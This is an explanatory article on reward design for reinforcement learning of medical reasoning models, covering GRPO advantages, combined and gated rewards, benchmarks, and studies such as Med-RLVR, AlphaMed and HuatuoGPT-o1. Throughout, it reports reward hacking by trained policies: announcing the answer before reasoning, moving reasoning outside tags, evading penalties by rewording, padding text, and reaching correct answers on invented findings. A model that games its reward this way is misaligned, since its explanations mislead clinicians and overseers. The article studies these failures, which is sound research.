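# Reward design for reinforcement learning of clinical reasoning: binary correctness rewards and hybrid rewards

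## How a reward trains a medical reasoning model

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities by trial and error. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a question, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. In medical work the questions are mostly exam items or written patient cases, and an answer is a passage of reasoning that ends in a diagnosis, a drug, a number or a plan.

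At this stage, the policy learns only from differences in score among its own attempts, without seeing worked solutions. A quality that the score doesn't measure will therefore improve only by chance, if at all.

### From human preferences to checkable answers

The first rewards used to train chat models came from people's preferences. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers fine-tune a model on answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers use the second model's scores to train the fine-tuned model, called the policy, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The preferences for Google's Med-PaLM 2 came from physicians' rankings, according to *Medical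 Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), published in January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, used a fixed procedure to compute the reward for mathematics and coding. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases. A format check of equal weight confirmed that the reasoning was between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them. During training, average accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

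This method suits mathematics because a program can usually recognise the right answer, but it only partly suits medicine. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) reproduces an exam question about a 27-year-old man with painful urination, white cells in the urine and a negative culture. The correct option is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. If the options are given, a program only has to match a letter. Without them, the policy may write "chlamydial urethritis", which any doctor would accept but a literal comparison would reject. If the question asks what to do next, several plans may be acceptable. The reasoning matters too, because a correct diagnosis can rest on a finding that the patient never had, and a clinician who reads the explanation may act on that finding. Ma and colleagues conclude that simple exact-match rewards "cannot capture complex clinical safety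 demands".

### Scoring a group of answers

The algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and behind much of the medical work that followed it, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of answers to one question and uses the group's average reward as the expectation. For answer *i* in a group of *G*, with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage is

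$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where *m* is the mean of the group's rewards and *s* is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy generates eight answers to the urination case and three name the right organism. A binary correctness reward gives those three a score of 1 and the other five a score of 0.

- The mean is 3/8, or 0.375.
- The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484.
- Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29.
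- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

(Some implementations divide by *G* − 1 when they compute the standard deviation, which gives +1.21 and −0.72.)

The update then raises the probability of every token in the three correct answers and lowers it for every token in the other five. To limit these changes, the objective gives no further gain once a token's probability has moved a set distance in the intended direction from its value at sampling time, and a separate penalty grows as the policy departs from a reference copy of itself. In DeepSeek-R1's first experiment, each training step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Shao and colleagues had sampled 64 answers per question.

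Dividing by the standard deviation gives a single correct answer out of eight an advantage of +2.65, while each of seven correct answers gets only +0.38. A rare success therefore moves the policy much further than a common one, whether it came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. Some later variants of GRPO drop the division, partly to remove this dependence on difficulty.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. Software avoids dividing zero by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator or skipping the group. Either way, as Shen and colleagues explain, the advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. When the policy answers a question correctly nine times in ten, 43% of groups of eight are entirely correct, and the same share are entirely wrong when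 it succeeds one time in ten. A training set therefore has to contain questions that the current policy gets right only some of the time.

A binary reward also cannot distinguish correct answers that use the facts of the case from those that invent findings. Suppose one of the three correct answers argues from the white cells and negative culture in the case, while another invents a urethral discharge and argues from that. Both name *Chlamydia*, so both score 1 and have an advantage of +1.29. Basic GRPO assigns that advantage to every token in an answer, so the sentence about the invented discharge becomes more likely along with the rest. The scoring rule checks only the final answer. *MedGuideX* (2026), for instance, evaluates models on exam questions with a parser that removes the reasoning before extracting the chosen option. A reward computed this way can discourage invented findings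 only when they lead to wrong answers on other questions. Those answers have negative advantages, which should make the model invent findings less often.

### Who scores, and what the score measures

Proposals to improve on the binary correctness reward often conflate the choice of scorer (a fixed rule or a trained model) with the choice of which quality to score (accuracy, safety, coherence or how well the evidence supports each claim). The grid below separates the two choices, with examples in each cell.

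| Quality measured | A fixed rule scores it | A trained model scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Match of an option letter; number within a tolerance | Verifier model that compares a free-text diagnosis with the reference |
| Safety | Check of the prescription against a list of dangerous drug pairs | Safety reward model; rubric criterion about urgent referral |
| Coherence | Check that the reasoning has the required structure | Process reward model that scores each step |
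| Evidence | Overlap between the image region that the policy marks and the region that an expert outlined | Verifier model that judges whether a cited passage supports a claim |
| Overall preference | No direct rule | Preference reward model |

The two columns are rule-based and model-based rewards. A binary correctness reward belongs in the accuracy row and can sit in either column, since either a program or a model may decide whether the answer is right. Likewise, "verifier" may mean a few lines of code or a large neural network. A preference reward model belongs in the model-based column by definition, and its single score combines whatever qualities influenced the people who compared the answers. In the usual form, which Shen and colleagues give, the difference between two answers' scores determines the predicted probability that an annotator prefers one to the other.

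A rubric reward normally sits in the right-hand column too, because a model has to judge whether an answer meets each written criterion. A single rubric can cover every row. A process reward differs from the others by scoring intermediate steps, and a rule or a model can supply the score for any of these qualities. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, trace the interest in process rewards to models reaching correct answers by incorrect reasoning. Shao and colleagues built a version of GRPO for these rewards, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. An early error can therefore receive a different advantage from the rest of the answer. The drawback is that a person, a rule or a model has to judge every step.

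A hybrid reward draws on both columns, and a multi-dimensional reward draws on more than one row, so a reward can be one without being the other. A string match that falls back on a verifier model when the wording differs is hybrid, but it still measures only accuracy. If a single judge model grades both accuracy and safety, the reward is multi-dimensional but not hybrid, because it uses no rule. The distinction matters because the two changes fix different problems. A better verifier model handles synonyms, but it doesn't catch a dangerous dose unless it also checks doses.

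A score's name does not reliably show where it belongs on the grid. Ma and colleagues describe a common medical reward with a "logic" component that is supposed to assess the causal coherence of the reasoning, but the method they give for computing it is a format validator, a program that checks tags and the syntax of steps. A policy can therefore earn full marks for logic even when its reasoning is clinically unsound.

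### Combining several scores

GRPO needs a single reward, or at least a single advantage, for each answer, so a reward with several parts needs a rule for combining them. DeepSeek-R1's later training stage largely avoided combining its learned scores by sending each general query to only one of two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 comparisons, and the safety model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe". This separation is seldom possible for medical answers, because the same paragraph has to be both correct and safe.

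The simplest combination is a weighted sum. Ma and colleagues give the typical form:

$$R_{total} = \alpha R_{accuracy} + \beta R_{logic} + \gamma R_{grounding}$$

Here α, β and γ are weights that the designer picks, and grounding means the overlap with an expert's outline on a medical image. A sum doesn't show how much each component contributed to the total. Suppose accuracy and safety are worth one point each and have equal weights. A correct answer that recommends a dangerous drug then gets the same total, one point, as a wrong but harmless answer. If both are in the same group, they also get the same advantage, regardless of how the other answers score.

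Unequal weights break that tie but create others. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and safety and evidence have weights of 0.25 each, an answer that is correct, unsafe and unsupported gets the same score as one that is wrong, safe and well supported. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves that, in general, GRPO on a weighted sum treats all combinations of scores with the same weighted total identically.

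Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that the normalisation loses further information. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If one answer satisfies neither criterion, the other therefore gets the same advantage whether it satisfies one or both. The researchers instead normalise each reward separately within the group, add the results and then rescale across the whole training batch. This beat ordinary GRPO throughout their experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on AIME problems for one small model. They did not test the method on medical tasks.

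This example shows how much the remedy helps in a clinical setting. Of eight answers, two are correct and safe, one is correct but unsafe, and five are incorrect but safe. The last column omits the rescaling across the batch, which does not change the order.

| Answer | Number in group | Sum of scores | Advantage from the sum | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and safe | 2 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.67 |
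| Correct but unsafe | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −1.35 |
| Wrong but safe | 5 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.40 |

Separate normalisation breaks the tie in the direction a clinician would want, but partly by luck. Suppose instead that only one of the eight answers is correct but it is unsafe, and four of the wrong answers are safe. The correct but unsafe answer has an advantage of +1.65, and each wrong but safe one has +0.62. Whichever quality splits the group more unevenly gets more weight, regardless of how the designer judges the relative harm. This supports the objection in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) that separate normalisation is still a form of implicit weighting, open to the same interference between conflicting goals.

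Liu and colleagues found that raising the weight on the most important objective does not reliably make the policy prioritize it. When one objective is much easier than another, the policy often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights. A medical model could, for example, learn to add a sentence advising the patient to consult a doctor instead of learning to diagnose a rare disease, which may be beyond its ability for most of the training run.

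They had more success with a gate, which pays one reward only when another has reached a threshold. Call the reward that has to wait *a*, the reward that opens the gate *b* and the threshold *t*. The policy then receives

$$a \times [\, b \ge t \,]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails.

If credit for accuracy depends on safety, the correct but unsafe answer drops to 0 and the wrong but safe one stays at 1. If credit for safety depends on accuracy, the scores are reversed. This kind of condition, called a gate, requires the designer to decide which criterion takes priority, which a sum leaves unclear. MedAgent-R1, a later medical system, applies a gate to evidence. When very few answers meet the condition, the gated part of the reward can be zero for every answer in a group, in which case it has no effect on training.

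The weight can also change with performance. A designer might give safety a small weight until the policy answers half of the questions correctly, then a larger one. All the answers in a group are still scored with the same weights, so the comparison among them stays fair. However, the total reward becomes harder to interpret over time, because the same answer can earn different rewards early and late in training.

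### Reward hacking

Each of these scores is a proxy for something that can't be measured directly at the scale of training. Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. This doesn't require intent, because the update reinforces whatever behavior scored well. If exploiting a flaw in the scoring is easier than achieving the goal, the policy tends to learn to exploit the flaw.

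DeepSeek reported that during training with its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the policy's results on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, got worse. It therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage.

A reward's weaknesses depend on what computes it. Shen and colleagues report that policies usually exploit fixed rules through format, length and gaps in the test cases. They consider trained reward models the most vulnerable, because these models learned from a finite set of answers and long training pushes the policy towards text unlike any of them. General-purpose models used as judges tend to overrate long or flattering answers. The penalty for departing from the reference copy slows the exploitation of all these rewards, but it cannot correct a bad score. In medicine, Ma and colleagues warn of policies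 that adjust their formatting to satisfy the rules without changing their medical logic.

### The benchmarks

DeepSeek could see the problem because it tracked a result that did not come from the reward model. Medical studies rely on a handful of public tests for the same purpose.

- **MedQA** consists of questions from medical licensing exams. Jin and colleagues collected 12,723 in English, with 10,178 for training and 1,273 for testing, and most describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis, a treatment or a mechanism.
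- **MedMCQA**, from Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, has more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, across 21 subjects.
- **PubMedQA** asks research questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. The model reads an abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe; Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, had experts label 1,000 items.
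- **MedXpertQA** is a harder exam set of 4,460 questions in 17 specialties, from Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*. Nearly half involve images.
- **HealthBench** has 5,000 health conversations, for which physicians wrote the grading rubrics. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, and that leading models' worst-case performance was about a third lower than their average.

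HealthBench is the only one of the five that grades a whole free-text reply. In the other four, the model chooses from a set of options. Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong answer from each English MedQA question, leaving four options, but *MedGuideX* tests models on a version with five, so MedQA scores are comparable only when the versions match. Text questions in MedXpertQA have about ten options, and *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests, scores them 1 for the right letter and 0 for anything else.

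Lucky guesses also affect training. If a policy guesses blindly on a four-option question, 90% of groups of eight responses contain at least one correct answer, and the reasoning that preceded the lucky guess gets a positive advantage. With ten options, the figure falls to 57%.

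## Med-RLVR and AlphaMed: rewarding the right option letter

Multiple-choice medical exams provide something close to the answer keys that DeepSeek used in mathematics, and public datasets contain some 200,000 questions with known answers. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek-R1, a Microsoft Research team tested whether a small model could learn medical reasoning from the correct option letters alone (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *MED-RLVR*). They used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the common term for training on a score that a fixed check computes.

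Their reward has three values:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the format is valid but the letter is wrong} \\ 1 & \text{if the format is valid and the letter is right} \end{cases}$$

A valid answer puts the reasoning between one pair of tags and the option letter between another. The program checks the format first, so an answer with the right letter but the wrong format still loses a point. It does not check the content of the reasoning.

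Med-RLVR trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that had learned to continue text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The training used Proximal Policy Optimization and included no worked solutions. It made ten passes through the 10,178 training questions in the original version of MedQA, which has more than four options per question.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of the base model on the same questions and letters using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The two copies did about equally well on the MedQA test set. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad exam set in which most questions have ten options, the copy trained with reinforcement learning was about 8 percentage points more accurate. Neither copy had trained on these questions.

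The 8-point difference could come from how the two models were trained or from what they wrote at test time, since the fine-tuned copy had learned to output a letter with no reasoning. The comparison therefore can't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning produced reasoning that carries over to new questions and that the fine-tuned copy probably relied on shortcuts specific to MedQA.

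### Six stages of training

The researchers also read the policy's answers throughout training and divided the run into six stages. In the first stage, the policy left out the tags and wrote short, loose answers, each of which received a one-point penalty. Some of these answers already contained reasoning, so the base model had some reasoning ability before training. In the second stage, the policy used the tags, but its answers were rambling. By the third, it followed the format and reasoned more concisely.

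In the fourth stage, the model began to state its answer at the start of the reasoning. A passage might open with "The correct answer is C" and then defend that choice, and the passages became much shorter. A language model writes from left to right, so the text after the letter can justify the choice but can't have influenced it. A correct letter earns a reward of 1 whether the reasoning comes before or after it. Zhang and colleagues had not seen this behavior reported in mathematics or coding. They suspect that the list of options causes it, because with only a few candidates in the prompt, some answers will name the right one immediately, and the update then makes that opening more common.

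In the fifth stage, the policy used a different exploit, moving its reasoning outside the tags. In one example, about a woman with abdominal pain, the response works through the options before the opening tag and then puts only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" where the reasoning belongs. A clinician might mind this less than the fourth-stage behavior, since the analysis at least precedes the answer.

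In the sixth and last stage, the reasoning returned to its tags in a shorter form, although some answers still exploited the reward. Two sample answers show the change from the third stage. Both respond to a question about which drug to add to aspirin for a 65-year-old man with chest pain, hypertension and asthma. The third-stage answer considers every option but is muddled. It recommends beta-blockers in one sentence and rejects propranolol, a beta-blocker, in another, without mentioning the asthma that makes propranolol dangerous. The sixth-stage answer is tidier, at two sentences, but doesn't compare the alternatives. It picks clopidogrel, citing acute coronary syndrome and an ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) of 58% as reasons for antiplatelet therapy. An ejection fraction of 58% is normal and gives no reason to prescribe the drug.

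Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. When they penalised wrong letters, accuracy fell slightly and the policy revealed the answer early more often. When they penalised early disclosure, the policy still revealed the answer early, but in different wording. They saw similar patterns in a seven-billion-parameter model. Larger models or starting from supervised fine-tuning might help, but they left that for later work. They also found no "aha moments", the passages of self-checking reported in studies of mathematics, and suggest that exam questions may require less reasoning.

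### AlphaMed

Three months later, *Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied an even simpler reward to larger models. Its system, AlphaMed, earns 1 if the response ends with the correct letter in a box and 0 otherwise. The rule requires no tags around the reasoning, which removes the fifth-stage exploit, but it doesn't discourage the model from giving its answer before the reasoning. The team used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters for 300 steps, sampling eight answers to each of 64 questions per step.

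The main comparison model was HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which had been trained on reasoning written by the commercial model GPT-4o and then with scores from a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a medical model needed either kind of training. Before training their 8B model, they had it answer each question five times and sorted the questions into six levels of difficulty, from five correct answers to none. They then drew 200 questions per level from each of three datasets to make three training sets of 1,200 questions each.

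Training on any one of the three improved the 8B model on all six benchmarks, by up to 15.5 points on MedQA and 8.8 on MedXpertQA. All three versions roughly matched or beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, and all three beat it on MedXpertQA. Average accuracy across the six benchmarks varied with the source of the questions.

| Source of training questions | Trained on 1,200 | Trained on 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.96% | 59.88% |
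| MedMCQA | 57.41% | 58.76% |
| PubMedQA | 55.71% | 55.58% |

Combining the MedQA and MedMCQA sets raised the average further, and adding PubMedQA then lowered it. A program generates PubMedQA's training questions by turning research abstracts into yes-or-no questions and picking the answer by checking for negation words. The policy learned these quickly, with its reward levelling off after about 20 steps. A growing share of the groups of sampled answers were entirely correct or entirely wrong, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The researchers propose question length as a rough guide to how much a model can learn from a question, since MedQA's long patient cases worked best. With only three datasets, however, the effect of length is hard to separate from the effects of label quality or the number of options.

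Question difficulty had a less consistent effect. Adding harder levels to the training set steadily raised accuracy on MedXpertQA, while accuracy on the other benchmarks fluctuated. Training only on the two hardest levels improved accuracy on MedXpertQA but lowered it on the other benchmarks. One possible reason is that the starting model had answered these questions correctly at most once in five attempts, so many of the early rewards may have been for lucky guesses.

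The full AlphaMed system outscored DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading general models of the time, on MedXpertQA. All of these results measure accuracy. As evidence of reasoning, Liu and colleagues present sample answers in numbered steps, which they describe as reasoning that emerged without being taught. However, the starting model could already do this on request, and they used a prompt with the instruction to "reason step by step" when grading difficulty. They did not score whether the steps were medically correct or whether the final letter depended on them.

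The size of the gain also depends on more than the reward. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8B model on MedQA with a binary correctness reward, and accuracy rose from 59.1% to 62.1%, about a fifth of AlphaMed's 15.5-point gain. On MedXpertQA, accuracy rose by 2 points. Their training settings and selection of questions differed from AlphaMed's.

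### Penalties for leaked answers and broken structure

Med-RLVR had exposed two exploits without fixing either. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to remove both by subtracting penalties from the reward:

$$R_{total} = w_b R_{binary} - w_a P_{answer} - w_s P_{structural}$$

They set the weights to 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3.

- *R*_binary is 1 for a right letter in the correct format, 0 for a wrong letter in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong letter in the wrong format.
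- *P*_answer targets early disclosure. A small language model converts the reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for a set of giveaway phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the closest match exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity.
- *P*_structural is a fixed penalty for writing more than a set number of words before the reasoning tag.

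Suppose the policy picks the right letter but leaks it, and the similarity is 0.8. Its reward falls from 1 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so it would earn more by choosing the same letter without the leak. The penalty therefore discourages leaks whenever the detector works. However, the formula doesn't define *R*_binary for a right letter in the wrong format, which is what a successful exploit of the tags produces.

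Tarek and Beheshti trained two models of about three billion parameters on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two sets. The hacking rate is the share of answers with a leak or too much text before the tag.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking rate | MMLU-Pro health accuracy | MMLU-Pro health hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
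| Llama, trained without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, trained with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, untrained | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

For Qwen, the penalties sharply reduced hacking without reducing accuracy. With penalties, Llama improved a little on MedQA, but on the unfamiliar questions it was less accurate and hacked more than the version without them. The samples are small and the spread is wide, with a reported margin of ±30 points on Qwen's 40%.

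A larger problem is that the researchers measured hacking with the same phrase list and word count they had used in the reward, so they would have missed a policy that had learned a new way to leak the answer. Their breakdown by type of violation also shows that leaks were rare from the start, so the leak penalty had little to prevent. Without the penalties, at most 1% of answers leaked and 13% had too much text before the tag; with them, the figures were 0% and 2%. Nearly all the improvement came from shorter preambles, which a word count detects reliably.

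It may not prevent many, because the rule compares the whole reasoning passage with a handful of short phrases and doesn't check where a phrase occurs. A long passage that opens with the letter and then discusses the patient may not resemble any of them. The list also includes "We can conclude the answer is", a natural way to end genuine reasoning, so the rule could penalize a short, sound argument. Med-RLVR's policy had already evaded a similar penalty by rewording, so such rules will most likely suppress only the listed phrasings, and the policy can still choose an answer first and explain it afterwards.

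The other evaluations don't resolve this. Fifteen people with college degrees but no clinical expertise compared answers from the penalised Llama with answers from the untrained one. They preferred the penalised model's answer in 74 of 150 comparisons and the untrained model's in 25, but they never saw answers from the version trained without penalties. The researchers also had two models, GPT-4o and Google's MedGemma, grade 50 answers, and their scores for reasoning quality were almost uncorrelated. MedGemma rated one answer as compliant even though the answer diagnosed salicylate poisoning in a man with a normal salicylate level and stated, with no basis in the case, that he was already taking the antidote fomepizole.

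In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) of TachyHealth report the same difficulty with length in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on medical multiple-choice questions. A penalty on long answers cut the average length from about 1,430 tokens to 245 before it recovered to 465, and some of the shorter answers were badly written and seemed to contain invented material. The team replaced the penalty with a reward that favored short correct answers and, to encourage exploration, long wrong ones. The model then padded its text with repeated phrases, so they added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences.

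### Partial credit for hospital billing codes

Partial credit might give the policy more information than a single point for the right answer. Hospital billing is a good test of this because a fixed rule can recognise a partly correct answer. US hospitals assign each inpatient stay to a diagnosis-related group, one of more than 700 codes that help determine the payment. The code depends on the main diagnosis or procedure and on whether complications or other illnesses made the stay more costly.

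In *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers at the Mayo Clinic and the University of Illinois trained a 7-billion-parameter model to assign these codes from discharge summaries. An answer in the wrong format scored −2 and got no credit for accuracy. For answers in the right format, they compared three reward schemes.

| Code that the policy gives | All or nothing | Dense partial credit | Balanced partial credit |
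|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the main diagnosis correct | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Only the complications correct | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Not a real code | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| **Accuracy after training** | **40.1%** | **38.5%** | **38.1%** |

The all-or-nothing reward outperformed the alternatives by about two points on a test set of 26,244 cases. More surprisingly, partial credit hardly improved accuracy even on the parts it rewarded. Accuracy on the main diagnosis was 52.8% with all-or-nothing scoring and slightly lower with either alternative, while accuracy on complications rose by at most 0.6 points with partial credit. The researchers suspect that the policy converged too early on getting the easier parts right.

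GRPO's arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose one of eight answers is fully correct, six get only the diagnosis right and one gets only the complications right. All-or-nothing scoring gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each. Dense partial credit gives the correct answer only +1.44 and each of the six diagnosis-only answers +0.16, so the update makes six incomplete codes more likely when the aim is to replace them.

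This policy, too, drifted towards naming its answer first. The team subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever a code appeared in the first 50 tokens of the reasoning. Unlike Med-RLVR's penalty, this one worked, and the policy began to reason before it answered. A billing code is a fixed phrase from an official list, so it is probably harder to disguise than an exam answer. But accuracy fell from 38.5% to 35.5%. The researchers' explanation is that the model does better when it recalls a code directly than when it reasons its way to one. If so, answering early improves accuracy, and a reward for accuracy alone will favor it.

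An explanation written after the choice may still be useful to a reader. Four physicians rated the finished system's explanations for 30 cases, giving a median score of 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy, despite occasional factual errors. They rated only the text, so their scores do not show how the model arrived at the code.

In the same experiments, the effect of the reward depended heavily on what the model could already do. Without prior fine-tuning on billing cases, the policy never found correct codes, so there were no successes to reinforce. After fine-tuning on half of the full dataset, reinforcement learning raised single-answer accuracy from 44.6% to 52.8%, but lowered the chance that at least one of eight answers was right from 75.3% to 64.2%. The policy chose more consistently among codes it could already produce, and its answers became less varied.

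### The case for the binary reward, and its limits

The billing result and practical considerations both support the simplest scheme, a binary correctness reward. It needs no second model in memory, no fees for a commercial judge and no physicians to write criteria. AlphaMed's pilots used 1,200 public questions each. Two laboratories with the same answer key will give the same answer the same score, which no judge model guarantees. A confident tone or a longer explanation also can't turn a wrong letter into a right one. The exploits in Med-RLVR changed the reasoning and its layout but didn't get wrong letters marked as correct.

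What the policy can do is guess. Guo and colleagues express the chance that flawed reasoning still ends in the right letter as

$$P(\text{right letter} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}) = (1 - \lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is how strongly the model favors the right option for other reasons, for instance because the wrong ones are implausible. Take four options, λ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.6. The chance is 0.30 + 0.125, or 42.5%. Expanding the list to ten options lowers it to 35%, whereas keeping four and making the wrong ones tempting enough to halve *s* lowers it to 27.5%.

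They then measured how often a correct option letter followed flawed reasoning, using a judge model whose verdicts people checked. On MMLU-Pro, the rate was 24.1% with two options and 9.5% with ten. On MedQA, it fell from 26.0% to 11.0% when they replaced weak wrong options with wrong options that the policy tended to choose. Weak options also led to shorter answers during training, as the policy learned to skip detail.

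Some developers avoid the problem by deleting the options and asking for a short written answer. Guo and colleagues tried three versions of this. Llama's average accuracy on five medical tests rose from 49.5% with the original questions to between 50.5% and 50.9%, but Qwen2-7B's did not improve. More tempting wrong options helped both models more, raising Llama's average to 51.9% and Qwen2-7B's from 40.9% to 42.6%. The policy apparently learns a distinction from a tempting wrong answer that it does not learn from an open question. Improving the wrong options only works for exams, however. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice is an artificial setting, far from writing a report or talking with a patient.

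Even if models never guessed, a reward for the correct letter would not depend on their reasoning. Adly and colleagues saw their model reach correct letters through illogical or factually wrong reasoning, although they don't report how often. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), training on answers alone raised accuracy but also increased fabrication. Outside medicine, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two properties that accuracy doesn't measure: whether the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer, and whether that reasoning is sufficient to support the answer. Training on outcomes alone could raise accuracy without improving either. Adding both properties to the reward improved them, as did first fine-tuning the model on a small set of expert reasoning.

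## HuatuoGPT-o1: a language model checks free-text answers

Removing the answer options from an exam question prevents a policy from guessing a letter, but it also means a program can't score the answer by matching letters. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, turned exam questions into open ones and used a second language model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each free-text answer matched a reference. It appeared in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek-R1. Later projects copied the design. *CURE-Med* (2026), for example, trains a multilingual medical model with GPT-4o as the verifier and an almost identical true-or-false prompt.

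### From exam questions to open questions

The team started with 192,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA. They dropped short questions, questions that three small models all answered correctly, questions that asked for the incorrect option, and questions with several right answers. GPT-4o then removed those that looked too simple, had an ambiguous answer or made no sense without the options. It rewrote the rest as open questions, each with one short reference answer. This left 40,000 questions.

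One of the questions describes a 30-year-old woman with fever, chills and jaundice after a trip to India, and asks for the most severe complication of her condition. The exam's options were heart block, facial paralysis, cerebral edema and aplastic crisis. The open version keeps "cerebral edema" as the reference answer but removes the options, which had helped make that answer unique. In the conference version of the work, *Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs through Medical Verifiable Problems* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a sample response gives cerebral malaria instead, and a verifier has to decide whether to accept that answer.

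The team used half of the questions for supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote its reasoning and an answer to each question, and the verifier compared the answer with the reference. If the verifier rejected the answer, GPT-4o revised its work using one of four randomly chosen strategies, such as backtracking or trying a new path. The team discarded a question after 12 rejected answers. In one case, a 51-year-old man had heart failure and an irregular heartbeat. GPT-4o's first three answers for the cause were alcohol, poor blood supply to the heart, and alcohol again, although the case doesn't mention drinking. The verifier accepted the fourth answer, a chronic fast heart rhythm.

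GPT-4o then rewrote each successful search, including the failed attempts, as a continuous monologue with words like "hmm" and "wait", and the policy learned to reproduce it. In the original search, a rejection by the verifier prompted each revision, though the monologue reads as self-correction. The finished model gets no feedback from the verifier when it answers a new question.

### A true-or-false reward

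The other 20,000 questions went into reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization. The verifier's prompt contains the policy's response and the reference answer, and asks for "True" or "False". The reward is

$$r = r' - \beta\,\text{KL}, \qquad r' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier returns True} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the verifier returns False} \\ 0 & \text{if the policy does not reason before answering} \end{cases}$$

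KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the fine-tuned model it started as, and β is 0.03. The 0.1 rewards format, since a wrong answer with reasoning scores slightly higher than an answer without reasoning.

Using a large model as the verifier makes this score tolerant of differences in wording, but the score still measures only correctness. The verifier doesn't receive the reasoning that precedes the response, so it can't penalize invented findings there. Its prompt also omits the question, so it can't use the patient's details to judge whether a different answer is acceptable.

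The team checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand. They compared GPT-4o with exact matching, which uses a pattern search to find the reference answer in the response, and with a smaller verifier that they had fine-tuned on 20,000 scored examples to avoid GPT-4o's fees.

| Verifier | Correct judgements, fine-tuning stage | Correct judgements, reinforcement stage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.5% | 94.5% |
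| Fine-tuned 8B model | 94.0% | 91.0% |
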